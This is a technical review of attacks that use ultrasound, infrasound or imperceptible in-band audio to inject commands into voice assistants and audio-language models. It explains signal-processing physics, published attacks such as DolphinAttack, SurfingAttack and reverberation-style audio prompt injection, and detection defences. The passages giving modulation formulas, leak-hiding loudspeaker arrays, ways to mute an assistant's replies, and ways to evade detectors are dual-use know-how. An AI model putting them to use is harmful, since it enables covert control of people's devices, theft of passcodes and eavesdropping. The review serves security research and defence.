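# Signals people cannot perceive as attack routes into multimodal AI models

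## How a signal nobody perceives can reach a model

A multimodal AI model takes in sound, images or both, in addition to text. A chain of hardware and software called the front end carries the physical signal (or the file) to the model's first learned layer. It consists of a microphone or camera, filters, a converter that turns voltages into numbers, and programs that rescale those numbers and cut them into pieces. The front end responds to a somewhat different set of signals than human ears and eyes do. For more than a decade, security researchers have used that difference to feed voice assistants, cameras and, more recently, language models input that people nearby do not notice.

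Some signals that people do not perceive are out-of-band, meaning they lie outside the range people can hear or see but still reach a system's input. Examples are ultrasound (sound above about 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 vibrations a second), infrasound (below about 20 hertz) and infrared light. The rest are hidden in-band signals, which are changes within the audible or visible range that people overlook but a model responds to. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019), the first survey of out-of-band attacks, defines the band by the frequencies a sensor's designers intended rather than by human perception. The two definitions mostly agree, because designers build microphones for audible sound and ordinary cameras for visible light. They differ for an 18 kHz tone, which most adults cannot hear but which falls inside a microphone's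 intended band.

### From air pressure to numbers

Sound is a fluctuation in air pressure. In the chip-sized microphones of phones and smart speakers, the pressure bends a thin membrane beside a fixed, perforated plate. The membrane and plate form a capacitor with a nearly constant charge, so a change in the gap between them changes the voltage. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017), an early demonstration of ultrasonic commands to voice assistants, describes the remaining steps. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, an analogue low-pass filter then weakens everything above the audible range, and a converter measures what remains at regular intervals, typically 44,100 times a second.

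The order of these parts matters. Ultrasound passes through the membrane and the amplifier first, so any changes they make to it happen before the filter removes the ultrasound itself.

Sampling means measuring a signal at regular instants. According to the sampling theorem, samples taken at a given rate determine a signal unambiguously only if the signal contains no frequencies at or above half that rate. This limit is 22.05 kHz at 44,100 samples a second, and 8 kHz at 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech. A tone above the limit appears in the recording as a false lower tone unless a filter removes it before it reaches the converter. This effect is called aliasing.

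Take a 17 kHz tone, cos(2π · 17,000 · t), sampled 16,000 times a second with no anti-aliasing filter. Sample number n falls at t = n/16,000, so its value is

cos(2π · 17,000 · n/16,000) = cos(2πn + 2π · 1,000 · n/16,000) = cos(2π · 1,000 · n/16,000).

The term 2πn is a whole number of turns, so it does not change the sample values. The samples are therefore exactly those a 1 kHz tone would have produced. The inaudible tone has become an easily audible one, and no later software can tell the two apart because their samples are identical. A 15 kHz tone gives the same result. In general, a sampled tone appears at a frequency equal to the difference between its original frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling rate.

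Aliasing can also happen in software. Suppose a phone records at 48,000 samples a second and a model expects 16,000. A correct resampling program filters out everything above 8 kHz before discarding samples. If a program skips the filter and just keeps every third sample, a 17 kHz tone in the recording becomes a 1 kHz tone at the model's input. Aliasing can thus move an inaudible signal into the audible range. The ultrasonic commands in *DolphinAttack* instead reach that range through the microphone's nonlinearity (its output is not exactly proportional to its input), and they work even with the filter in place.

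### From numbers to audio tokens

An audio-language model, a language model that takes audio directly as input, usually works on a converted form of the recording rather than its raw samples. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Software resamples the recording to 16 kHz and converts it into a mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands during each short window of time. Each window lasts 25 milliseconds (400 samples), and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds.

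*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, describes the conversion step by step. Software cuts the recording into overlapping windows, and a Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency in each window. A mel filter then groups these frequencies to imitate the ear, which distinguishes low tones more finely than high ones. The usual formula places a frequency f at 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) on the mel scale. Frequencies below 1 kHz take up an eighth of the range from 0 to 8 kHz in hertz, but about a third of it on the mel scale. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each group, since perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity.

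A trained network called an encoder then condenses the table. In *OmniVinci* (2025), 30 seconds of audio become 3,000 spectrogram columns, which the encoder reduces to 750 lists of numbers called embeddings. The language model handles embeddings the same way it handles words. The Qwen encoder compresses further, to one embedding for every 160 milliseconds.

Other models use discrete tokens. A program matches each short stretch of sound to the closest entry in a fixed codebook and passes on that entry's number. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) resamples audio to 24 kHz and turns every 600 samples into one of 4,096 codes, or 40 tokens a second. Some models combine continuous embeddings with discrete tokens. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses them side by side, 25 of each per second. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a tokenizer describes each of 25 frames a second with 20 discrete tokens,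 and a second network merges four frames at a time into a single embedding.

At least one recent model does without most of this processing. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes smaller Gemma models with a mel front end and a 12-billion-parameter version that takes raw audio in 40-millisecond chunks. A simple projection passes each chunk, a list of 640 samples, directly into the language model. Abdullah and colleagues correctly observed in 2020 that audio systems, unlike image classifiers, often depended on features hand-coded by experts, but this difference is less general now.

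In all these designs, the sampling rate limits the highest frequency that can reach the model, to 8 kHz for Qwen3.5-Omni and Gemma 4 12B and 12 kHz for Apertus 1.5. If the resampling is correct, ultrasound cannot reach such a model as ultrasound.

Sampling sets no lower limit on frequency, so a recording can contain arbitrarily slow fluctuations unless the manufacturer or developer has included a filter that removes them. A mel spectrogram computed over 25-millisecond windows cannot show infrasound as a separate tone, because each window holds only half a cycle even at 20 Hz, but some of the energy can spill into the lowest bands. In a model that takes raw samples, infrasound would shift whole chunks of samples up or down. Ordinary volume adjustment might make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues scale every Apertus recording to the same peak level, so the speech ends up quieter if a strong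 infrasonic component sets that peak.

### What people can hear and see

The usual limits given for human hearing, 20 Hz and 20 kHz, are conventions. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of infrasound and audio-language models, describes 20 Hz as a convention tied to human audibility and notes that air readily carries slower fluctuations. The upper limit falls with age. Zhang and colleagues avoided tones between 18 and 20 kHz in the *DolphinAttack* work because children can still hear them. Near-ultrasound, at about 17 to 22 kHz, can be played by ordinary loudspeakers and is silent for most adults, but children may hear it. Loudness matters at both ends of the range, because a tone that is imperceptible at a low level may become noticeable at a high one. A claim that an attack is inaudible should therefore specify the listener and the sound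 level.

Microphones can also pick up sound outside the 20 Hz to 20 kHz range that their datasheets commonly give. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier acoustic research in which a small microphone picked up 0.5 to 20 Hz under controlled conditions, and unmodified smartphones recorded energy from explosions near 10 and 20 Hz. The phones' response fell off steeply at those frequencies, so these results show that detection is possible but give little indication of how strong a signal would be from across a room.

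Textbooks put the limits of human sight at wavelengths of roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. Silicon, the material of most camera sensors, responds to infrared light up to about 1,100 nanometres, so makers of ordinary cameras usually put an infrared-blocking filter in front of the sensor.

| Receiver | Approximate range | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human hearing | 20 Hz to 20 kHz | Convention; varies with age and loudness |
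| Microphone, by its datasheet | 20 Hz to 20 kHz | Intended use; a weaker response continues beyond |
| Recording at 44,100 samples a second | Up to 22.05 kHz | Half the sampling rate |
| Apertus 1.5, audio input | Up to 12 kHz | Half the sampling rate |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, audio input | Up to 8 kHz | Half the sampling rate |
| Human sight | 400 to 700 nm | Convention; varies with brightness |
| Silicon image sensor without a filter | Up to 1,100 nm | Properties of silicon |

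### From light to image patches

A camera sensor measures light at a grid of points, and the camera's software calculates red, green and blue values for each pixel. Infrared light has no separate value, so any that gets past the camera's infrared-blocking filter raises the other three. The picture then shows a patch of colour or brightness that nobody at the scene saw.

From there, a photograph and an image file are processed the same way. A decoder unpacks the file into pixels, software resizes the picture, and the model's front end cuts it into square patches. In Apertus 1.5, each 16-by-16-pixel block becomes one of 131,072 codes, so a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens. Gemma 4 12B projects 48-by-48-pixel patches directly into the language model, much as it does with raw audio.

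The main reason to resize a picture is to reduce the number of tokens it takes up. At Apertus's rate, a 12-megapixel photograph would take up almost 47,000 tokens, while the Gemma Team caps its vision encoders at between 70 and 1,120 tokens a picture, depending on the setting. But shrinking a picture means sampling it again more coarsely, which can cause aliasing, just as it does in sound. The small picture that reaches the model may contain a pattern that a person looking at the full-size original does not see.

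### Three different things called "inaudible"

News about silent attacks on AI tends to run three situations together. They differ in physics and also in what could stop them.

In one route, the hardware shifts an out-of-band signal into band. The attacker loads ordinary speech (the baseband) onto an ultrasonic wave (the carrier), and the microphone's nonlinearity recovers the speech (demodulation) before the signal reaches the low-pass filter. *DolphinAttack* worked this way, and *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) applies the principle to language models, using near-ultrasound and an ordinary consumer device as the receiver. The 8 kHz ceiling of a modern audio front end does not block the attack, because by then the recording contains the command at normal speech frequencies, and anyone who played it back would hear it.

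An out-of-band signal can also disturb the model while staying at its original frequency. In the infrasound study, Zhang and colleagues added a waveform between 5 and 20 Hz to recordings and tested six audio-language models. Accuracy at recognising emotions in speech fell by as much as 67 percentage points. The waveform contains no words, and a listener playing the recording back would notice little or nothing. This can work at low frequencies because, as explained above, the front end has an upper frequency limit but often no lower one. However, the experiments simulated reception by a microphone, and phone and laptop loudspeakers are poor sources of infrasound, so it is still unclear how well the effect would carry over to a real room.

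People can hear a hidden in-band signal but think nothing of it. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that the change resembled natural reverberation, the echo of a room. Across 13 models, the altered recordings produced the behaviour the researchers had chosen in 79 to 96 per cent of attempts on average, depending on the type of behaviour. The change occupies the same frequencies as the speech, so a filter that cuts off high or low frequencies cannot separate the two.

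### What an attacker can reach, and what for

An attacker can deliver the signal in an audio file or play it over the air. Someone who edits a file controls every sample, at least until a platform compresses or converts it. A signal played over the air has to work despite echoes, background noise and the distortion added by a loudspeaker and an unfamiliar microphone. A success rate measured on files is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work in a living room.

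Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to the input pushes the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. Chen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, noting that many providers publish their models or closely related ones. They also manipulated commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure with audio prepared on their own machines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built their infrasound waveform with one open model and used it unchanged on five others.

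These results seem to conflict with those of Abdullah and colleagues, who found in 2020 that audio optimised against one speech recogniser almost never worked on another, even when the two had the same architecture, training data and random starting point. The difference may partly reflect how much precision each attack needs. A perturbation calculated to produce one exact transcript is more fragile than interference that only has to make answers worse, and according to the same survey, attacks on feature extraction depend less on the particular model. The commercial agents also came from companies that publish related models, which may have helped the attacks transfer. This evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether audio attacks transfer between models.

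An attack is a prompt injection when someone places instructions in the model's input, as text, speech or an equivalent signal, so that the model follows them against the intent of the user or operator. In the direct form, as Chen and colleagues define it, the attacker controls the whole input and is typically the user, for instance a person trying to talk a model out of its safety rules (a jailbreak). In the indirect form, a third party hides the instruction in data, such as a meeting recording that the user asks the model to summarise. The attacker can neither see nor change the user's own request. Audio makes this easier because the same channel carries both material to analyse and instructions to follow. An ultrasonic command sent across a room fits neither form neatly, because it comes from a third party but arrives as if the user had spoken it.

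An attacker may want the system to carry out a command, such as making a phone call, searching the web or sending an email. Others may want it to give a manipulated answer, such as a summary containing a fraudulent link, or may only want it to stop working properly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen distinguish coarse attacks, which merely disrupt a measurement, from fine-grained ones, which make a chosen waveform appear at the sensor's output. A spoken command needs a fine-grained attack, because the words must still be intelligible after passing through the front end. Interference that is strong when it reaches the sensor can be enough to stop the system from working properly.

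## Ultrasonic commands to voice assistants, 2015 to 2020

By 2015 many phones, watches and smart speakers listened continuously for a wake word such as "OK Google" or "Alexa", and most of them then accepted commands from anyone. The main safeguard was that owners could hear a stranger's command and cancel it. The first attempts to get round this safeguard used sounds that speech recognisers interpreted as commands but people heard as noise.

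### Audible commands that people could not understand

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues exploited the information that speech recognisers discard. The title is a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers reduced a recorded command to the spectral features a recogniser uses, then reversed the calculation to produce sound, using noise for whatever the features did not specify. The result kept those features but lost much of what human listeners rely on. All the versions they chose for the final test worked on a Samsung phone about 30 centimetres from a pair of loudspeakers. More than 95 per cent of paid online listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly, but the median transcription of the mangled version was a complete misinterpretation.

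*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), by a larger team that included all four of those authors, repeated the test in a conference room with recorded background noise. Phones recognised 60 per cent of the mangled commands and 85 per cent of the normal ones, while listeners understood 41 and 81 per cent respectively. The results varied widely by command. Mangling "OK Google" cut human understanding from 89 to 22 per cent without reducing the phones' recognition. But 94 per cent of listeners' transcriptions of the mangled "call 911" still had the right meaning. The researchers concede that they were wrong to think that version unintelligible when they picked it.

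An attacker with access to the recogniser's parameters could do better. Carlini and colleagues calculated audio that led CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, through the right sequence of speech sounds much faster than a person would speak them. Only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners captured the meaning. Sphinx recognised a command played through a loudspeaker in 82 of 100 attempts, but that command took 32 hours to produce, and the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a nearly silent room.

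The commands were audible, which was a serious limit. In the conference room they reached the phones at about 88 decibels, far louder than conversation, and the phones recognised none from more than 3.5 metres away. An owner might not understand the noise but would hear it, and might then look at the phone. Vaidya and colleagues expected people to ignore it like other electronic noises in an office, but their listening tests measured whether people understood the commands, not whether they paid attention to them.

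The team did not try to make a command silent. Recognisers discard frequencies outside the range of speech, so the team assumed they would generally also discard a signal that nobody could perceive. This describes the filter fairly, but a sound can change before it reaches the filter.

### How two ultrasonic tones make an audible one

Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017), in *BackDoor*, showed that ordinary microphones turn suitably designed ultrasound into signals at audible frequencies. They were mainly interested in sending data to phones silently and in jamming hidden recorders. The effect comes from the microphone's nonlinearity. A perfectly linear microphone would return every tone at its original frequency. Real membranes and amplifiers come close to this for audible sound but less so for ultrasound. For an input s(t), the output is approximately

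output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

where A is the ordinary amplification and B is much smaller. Cubes and higher powers of the input also contribute a little, but when Roy and colleagues measured a real microphone, the cubic part barely rose above the noise.

In 2018, Roy, Shen and colleagues, in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, worked through an example with two ultrasonic tones, at 38 and 40 kHz:

s(t) = cos(2π · 38,000 · t) + cos(2π · 40,000 · t)

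Squaring this sum gives the square of each tone plus twice their product. A standard identity turns the product into two new tones, at the difference and the sum of the original frequencies:

2 · cos(a) · cos(b) = cos(b − a) + cos(a + b)

The table follows each part of the output to the microphone's low-pass filter, which in this example removes everything above 24 kHz.

| Part of the output | Frequencies it contains | What passes the filter |
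|---|---|---|
| A · s(t) | 38 and 40 kHz | Nothing |
| Square of each tone | 0 (a constant voltage), 76 and 80 kHz | The constant voltage |
| Twice the product of the tones | 2 and 78 kHz | The 2 kHz tone |

The recording therefore contains a 2 kHz tone, well within the range of speech. The tone forms inside the microphone, so a person in the room cannot hear it. In the 2017 experiments, seven listeners heard none of 100 different sounds made this way.

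The explanation requires the membrane to vibrate at ultrasonic frequencies. To check this, Roy and colleagues played a 60 kHz tone and found a clear 60 kHz signal in a microphone circuit just before its filter. They then played 45 and 50 kHz tones to products including an iPhone, a Samsung phone, a smartwatch, a camera, a laptop and hearing aids. All of them recorded a distinct 5 kHz tone, so this was a general property of microphones and not a fault in one model. Listeners and speech recognition software could make out fewer than 15 per cent of 2,000 words recorded within 3.5 metres of the jammer.

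### From a tone to a sentence

A voice command contains many frequencies that change from moment to moment. In the DolphinAttack work, also from 2017, Zhang and colleagues put a whole spoken command on an ultrasonic carrier through amplitude modulation, the method AM radio uses. The strength of the carrier rises and falls with the waveform of the speech. If m(t) is the speech and f is the carrier frequency, the loudspeaker plays

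s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

The microphone squares this. Since cos²(x) = ½ · (1 + cos(2x)), the squared term is

B · s(t)² = (B/2) · (1 + m(t))² · (1 + cos(2π · 2f · t))

The low-pass filter removes the part around 2f. It also removes A · s(t), which is still up at the carrier frequency. What remains is

(B/2) · (1 + m(t))² = B/2 + B · m(t) + (B/2) · m(t)²

The first term is a constant voltage and makes no sound. The second is the spoken command, back at its original frequencies. The third is a residue proportional to the square of the speech. As in the two-tone example, each frequency in the speech mixes with the carrier to produce the command, and the speech frequencies mix with one another to produce the residue.

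The ratio of the residue to the command is m(t)/2, so the residue is a tenth as strong as the command when m(t) is 0.2 and half as strong when m(t) is 1. Weaker modulation therefore makes the command cleaner but also quieter, so background noise can drown it out more easily.

Speech sent by ultrasound remains clear enough for a recogniser, but only narrowly. Zhang and colleagues recorded the word "Hey" on a Samsung phone, once from an ordinary loudspeaker and once from ultrasound, and compared the features a recogniser would extract from each recording with those of the original. The distortion score was 3.1 for the ordinary recording and 7.6 for the ultrasonic one. Recognisers generally work with scores below 8.

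The formula is also a simplification. When the team sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet by ultrasound, the recording contained extra tones at 800 Hz, 1,200 Hz and above. The squared term accounts for the 800 Hz tone but cannot produce a 1,200 Hz tone from a pure 400 Hz one, so other distortions in the circuit must have contributed. At some carrier frequencies the extra tones were stronger than the original, and the recogniser could no longer identify commands. This is one reason an attack that works on one device may fail on another.

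A digital filter cannot remove the command without also removing the owner's voice, because the command is already at ordinary speech frequencies by the time the converter measures the voltage. A defence has to keep ultrasound from reaching the microphone's membrane and amplifier, detect it before the analogue filter removes it, or look for subtler traces in the recording, such as the residue.

### What DolphinAttack achieved

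Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The devices included phones, tablets, a watch, laptops, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. In most tests, laboratory equipment played the ultrasound straight at the device's most responsive microphone, in a room with about 55 decibels of background noise. They counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser transcribed every word of the command correctly.

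Every model recognised the commands except an iPhone 6 Plus, which responded only to its wake word, from 2 centimetres. The distance at which commands worked varied widely. Successful commands included starting a video call on an iPhone, entering a destination in the Audi's navigation system, opening websites and switching devices to airplane mode, which cuts off their wireless connections.

| Device | Assistant | Farthest wake word | Farthest command |
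|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 87 cm | 88 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 8 cm | 58 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone SE | Siri | 25 cm | 30 cm |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 12 cm | 4 cm |

Only the iPhone 4s, the Echo and the Apple Watch accepted commands from more than a metre away. About half of the devices needed the source within roughly 30 centimetres. The distance varied among Apple products running the same assistant, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits mattered more than the speech recognition software. Two units of the iPhone SE gave similar results, so an attacker could practise on a phone of the same model as the victim's. Because the distance seems to depend on the hardware, the 2017 results can't be used to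 predict how far away an attack on a current phone would work.

An attacker has to wake the assistant before giving a command. The Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone, but Siri responded only to a voice resembling its owner's. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried the wake word in 89 others, of which 35 (39 per cent) worked. Once awake, Siri no longer checked who was speaking, and it recognised a test command in all 89 voices. The team also spliced together two versions of the wake word from pieces of other words in the "owner's" voice, and both woke the phone. Because the owner's voice in these tests was synthetic, the success rates may be different for real people.

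Noise affected longer phrases more. The researchers played recorded background sounds to an Apple Watch while sending it the wake word and the command "turn on airplane mode". Both worked every time in office noise. In café noise, at 65 to 75 decibels, the wake word still worked every time, but the command worked 80 per cent of the time. In street noise, at 75 to 85 decibels, the wake word worked 90 per cent of the time and the command 30 per cent. The recogniser is more likely to get a word wrong in a longer phrase, and a single wrong word counted as a failure. Language made little difference. In English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish, average success from 20 centimetres was between 96 and 100 per cent for each of three phrases.

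These tests required ultrasound at about 125 decibels, measured 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker. An audible sound at that level would be painfully loud. In a separate test at the same distance, the watch needed about 106 decibels to recognise a command every time, and the Galaxy S6 edge needed about 114.

### Why more power makes the attack audible

The command that the microphone recovers weakens quickly with distance because its strength depends on the square of the ultrasound's pressure. The pressure of sound from a small source halves when the distance doubles, so the recovered command falls to a quarter of its strength. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than speech, which weakens the command further. To keep the command at the same strength at twice the distance, an attacker must at least double the pressure at the source.

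But loudspeakers are nonlinear too. Doubling the pressure quadruples the loudspeaker's own squared output, which contains the spoken command at audible frequencies. If an attacker turns up the power far enough, people near the loudspeaker can hear the command. In 2018, Roy and colleagues asked five volunteers to rate the leaked sound at marked places around a building, and the volunteers could hear it at many of them. The researchers put the silent range of DolphinAttack against an Echo at about 5 feet, or 1.5 metres. They noted that another team had reached 10 feet, but with a partly audible attack.

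The BackDoor team had already encountered this leak in 2017, when their first method, amplitude modulation, produced an audible sound at the loudspeaker. They switched to frequency modulation, in which the carrier keeps a constant strength and the message changes its frequency. The square of such a wave contains only a constant and frequencies around twice the carrier, so nothing audible escapes. A second loudspeaker supplied a plain ultrasonic tone, and the two signals mixed only in the microphone. This works for sending data because software on the receiving phone can decode the message. A voice assistant processes its input as ordinary speech, without this decoding, so the method can't deliver a spoken command to it.

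For voice commands, Roy and colleagues split the signal between two loudspeakers in a different way. One plays only the carrier, cos(2πft), and the other plays only the modulated part, m(t) · cos(2πft). The first leaks a constant, which is silent, and the second leaks a signal proportional to m(t)², so neither leaks m(t) itself. At the microphone the two waves add up to (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft), the same signal as in the derivation above, and the microphone recovers the command as before.

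With enough power, the m(t)² leak becomes audible as a garbled noise. To weaken it, the team split the command's spectrum into narrow slices and played each slice through its own set of loudspeakers. When a loudspeaker squares a narrow slice, the differences between its frequencies are small, so much of the leak falls at very low frequencies, where human hearing is poor. Widely separated frequencies in the speech also no longer mix, because they pass through different loudspeakers.

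The leaks from all the loudspeakers still add up, so the placement of the cuts matters. If T(f) is the quietest sound people can hear at frequency f and L(f) is the total leak there, the best set of cuts makes the smallest value of T(f) − L(f) as large as possible. This keeps the leak as far as possible below the hearing threshold at the frequency where a listener is most likely to notice it.

The prototype had 61 small ultrasonic loudspeakers and divided the speech into six slices. Slicing reduced the leak from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to between 5 and 10 decibels below it. The team sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to smartphones while other loudspeakers played household and office noise. On average, half of the wake words succeeded from 24 feet (about 7 metres), and the maximum for a Samsung phone was 30 feet (about 9 metres). Complete commands had a slightly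 shorter range because the recogniser had to get every word right.

That is several times the range of DolphinAttack, but the attack still needed a fairly clear path. It worked across a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed because walls and glass weakened the ultrasound too much. Roy and colleagues had limited their amplifier to 6 watts and left open whether more power would get through. They also suggested that very strong ultrasound might trigger nonlinearity in the human ear and make the command audible. Air can have a similar effect at high intensities, and the team occasionally saw traces of it. A silent attack may therefore have a maximum range, however the loudspeakers are arranged.

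### Through the table instead of the air

In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent ultrasound through a table top. A small vibrating element on the underside produces the waves, and a phone lying on the table picks them up through its body. The microphone's nonlinearity then recovers the command in the usual way. Because the table guides the waves, they lose less strength with distance than sound spreading through a room, and they don't need a clear path through the air.

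SurfingAttack also allowed a two-way exchange with the assistant. A command first lowered the phone's volume so that a person nearby would be unlikely to notice the assistant's replies, and a microphone hidden under the table picked them up. An attacker could then have the assistant read out a passcode from a text message, or use the victim's phone to hold a call in a synthetic voice. An attacker using DolphinAttack could already spy on a room by making a phone start a call, but SurfingAttack added a way to collect the assistant's spoken answers. However, it requires access to the table beforehand, and the victim has to put the phone on it.

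### Was this a practical threat?

Ultrasonic attacks needed special equipment and worked at short range, and the assistant's spoken reply or lit-up screen could reveal them. For these reasons, they could reasonably be seen as a laboratory curiosity. Researchers found ways around each limitation, but these did not always work for the same attack.

Zhang and colleagues built a portable version of their equipment around a Samsung phone that could output unusually high frequencies. With the phone's own loudspeaker, it controlled an Apple Watch from 2 centimetres. Adding an amplifier, ultrasonic transducer and battery, which together cost less than three dollars, extended the range to 27 centimetres. Almost anyone could afford these parts, and the range might be enough to reach a phone on a neighbouring café table, but it is far too short to control a smart speaker across a room. At the lowest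 carrier frequencies, part of the portable version's signal fell below 20 kHz, and the researchers heard something like crickets.

Roy and colleagues answered the objection about range, but they needed an array of 61 loudspeakers. They argued that a determined attacker could put such equipment in a car or on a balcony and point it at devices in neighbouring homes. Their experiments support this for open windows and for people outdoors, but not for a closed house. The two projects showed that the attack could be cheap or long-range, but neither showed that it could be both at once.

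Zhang and colleagues also suggested hiding commands in an online video, so that the victim's own loudspeaker would play them to a nearby assistant. The attacker would then need no equipment near the victim, but the team's measurements suggest this would be difficult. Most phones of the time could not produce frequencies above 24 kHz, and many devices responded best to higher carrier frequencies. The team did not demonstrate this version, and attacks from ordinary loudspeakers became a separate line of research in the 2020s.

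The assistant's spoken replies could still alert the owner to an attack. An attacker could first use commands to dim the screen and turn down the volume, and Zhang and colleagues got such commands to work on at least one system. In 2015, Vaidya and colleagues had proposed playing a burst of noise during the reply to cover it. That might suit an attack that is already noisy, but it would reveal an ultrasonic one. The owner may also be absent, since people leave smart speakers on in empty rooms and phones on desks. SurfingAttack used a hidden microphone to pick up the quiet replies, which made them useful to the attacker. The DolphinAttack experiments tested whether devices carried out the commands, but not whether an unsuspecting owner nearby would notice a screen lighting up or a phone starting a call.

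## Detecting and blocking ultrasonic commands, 2018 to 2026

The surest defence against ultrasonic commands would be a microphone that does not turn ultrasound into speech. Most researchers have worked on software instead, because the microphones in phones and speakers already sold will not change. Stopping the attack in software is harder, because the recorded command differs from ordinary speech only in the side effects of the attack.

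### Stopping ultrasound at the microphone

A manufacturer has to weaken the ultrasound before it reaches the microphone's membrane, or make the membrane and amplifier respond more linearly to it. A better low-pass filter would not help, because the command forms in the membrane and amplifier, before the signal reaches the filter.

Even a modest reduction in ultrasound would weaken the command considerably, because the command's strength is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's pressure. If a cover over the sound inlet cut that pressure to a tenth (by 20 decibels), the recovered command would fall to a hundredth of its strength (by 40 decibels). To compensate, the attacker would have to produce ten times the pressure or move to roughly a tenth of the distance.

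The iPhone 6 Plus barely responded to ultrasonic commands in the DolphinAttack tests, probably because of its microphone. In *EarArray* (2021), Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggested turning a microphone's membrane away from the sound inlet. Ultrasound bends poorly round corners, so it would lose much of its strength on the way to the membrane, while speech would lose little. They left the idea for future work.

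A manufacturer could also add a second microphone that records ultrasound and raises an alarm. Roy and colleagues thought in 2018 that this would make detection easy. Either change would protect only new products, and a barrier starting at 20 kHz would still let through near-ultrasound, part of which lies inside the band that microphones are meant to record.

### Traces of the squared speech

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues proposed a software check alongside their DolphinAttack results. It used a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, to distinguish recovered ultrasonic commands from normal recordings. Zhang, Ji and colleagues later pointed out that the features it relied on vary a good deal between types of microphone.

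Roy and colleagues wanted a trace that an attacker could not avoid leaving. They found it in the residue (B/2) · m(t)², which the microphone adds to the recovered speech m(t). A voice consists of a fundamental tone, above 50 Hz, and harmonics at multiples of that frequency. For a single tone whose loudness a(t) changes slowly, m(t) = a(t) · cos(2πft), and the residue is

(B/2) · m(t)² = (B/4) · a(t)² + (B/4) · a(t)² · cos(2π · 2f · t)

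The term (B/4) · a(t)² does not depend on the pitch of the voice. It lies close to 0 Hz and varies with the square of the loudness. Each harmonic produces a similar term near 0 Hz, so these terms add up below about 20 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy.

Power below 50 Hz alone was not enough to identify an attack, because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce energy there and a quiet attack produces little. Roy and colleagues added two measurements. The first was how closely the power below 50 Hz follows the power of the voice's fundamental tone, since fan noise should not vary with what someone is saying. The second compared the heights of the recording's positive and negative peaks. The residue of an attack is a squared signal, which is never negative, so it pushes the waveform upwards, while the peaks of normal speech are about equally large in both directions. An ellipsoid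 drawn around the typical values of the three measurements separates attacks from genuine speech. The researchers set it once, without training it for each device or user.

The team also tried to defeat its own method. An attacker could transmit −m(t)² as a low-frequency sound to cancel the residue, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel to the microphone differently, so the cancelling signal would rarely match the residue. Adding noise below 50 Hz hides the residue's correlation with the voice but raises the power in that band, which is itself suspicious. The team made 4,000 evasion attempts, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more carefully designed distortions. Some of the results were too close to genuine speech in power and correlation, so the team added the comparison of peaks.

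The final test used 12 hours of recordings, 7 of attacks and 5 of people giving commands. When attackers did not try to evade detection, the method caught 99 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. The paper's summary gives slightly lower figures, 98 and 97 per cent, for attacks of all kinds. The share of correct alarms would be lower in a home, because attacks made up more than half of the test material. If the numbers of attacks and genuine commands were in proportion to the recorded hours, the 99 and 98 per cent figures imply a false alarm for almost 3 per cent of genuine commands. At that rate, in a household with one attack per thousand commands, about one alarm in thirty would be real.

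The method has also worked less well for other researchers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues found the uneven peaks on a Samsung phone but not on an iPhone 4s or an iPhone SE. Roy's team had recorded its defence data on Samsung phones and separate microphone chips. According to Zhang, Ji and colleagues, *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can conceal all three traces. Roy and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no mathematical proof and that someone might get past the defence.

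Two of the three measurements need the lowest frequencies, which a developer might filter out to protect a model from infrasound. The detector has to run before that filter.

### Cancelling the ultrasound

In an active defence proposed by He and colleagues, a separate transmitter emits an ultrasonic "guard" signal to detect and neutralise attacks. Detection can use the same microphone nonlinearity as the attack. When a known ultrasonic tone and the attacker's carrier reach the microphone together, they mix, and the recording contains an extra copy of the command, shifted by the difference between the two frequencies. Normal speech produces no such copy.

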